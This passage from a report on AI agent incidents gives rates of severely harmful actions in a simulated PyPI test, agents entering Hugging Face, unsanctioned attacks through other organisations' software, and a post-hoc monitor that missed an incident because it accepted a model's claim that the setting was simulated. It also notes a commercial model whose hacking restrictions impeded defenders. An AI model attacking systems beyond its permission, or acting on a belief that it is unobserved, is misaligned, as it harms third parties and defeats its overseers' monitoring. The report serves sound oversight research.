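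It is less certain whether developers can correct the behavior. Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI exercise and tested newer models on it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement within one generation, but 30 percent is still high. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they may do less harm to a real target than the test suggests.

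Monitoring could catch much of what remains. OpenAI estimates that its current system for checking models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen also caught the behavior reliably in tests. But another new monitor, which reviews the models' reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated.

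Safeguards can also hinder people defending against an attack. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to use a commercial model against OpenAI's agents, but the model's restrictions on hacking impeded their work. They switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Tests of OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, gave mixed results. OpenAI found that Astra was far less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to get around safety restrictions, according to SecurityWeek. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through other organizations' software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results may be right, because the two tests measured different things. A company can reduce the misbehavior it tests for while a related kind it doesn't test for becomes more common.
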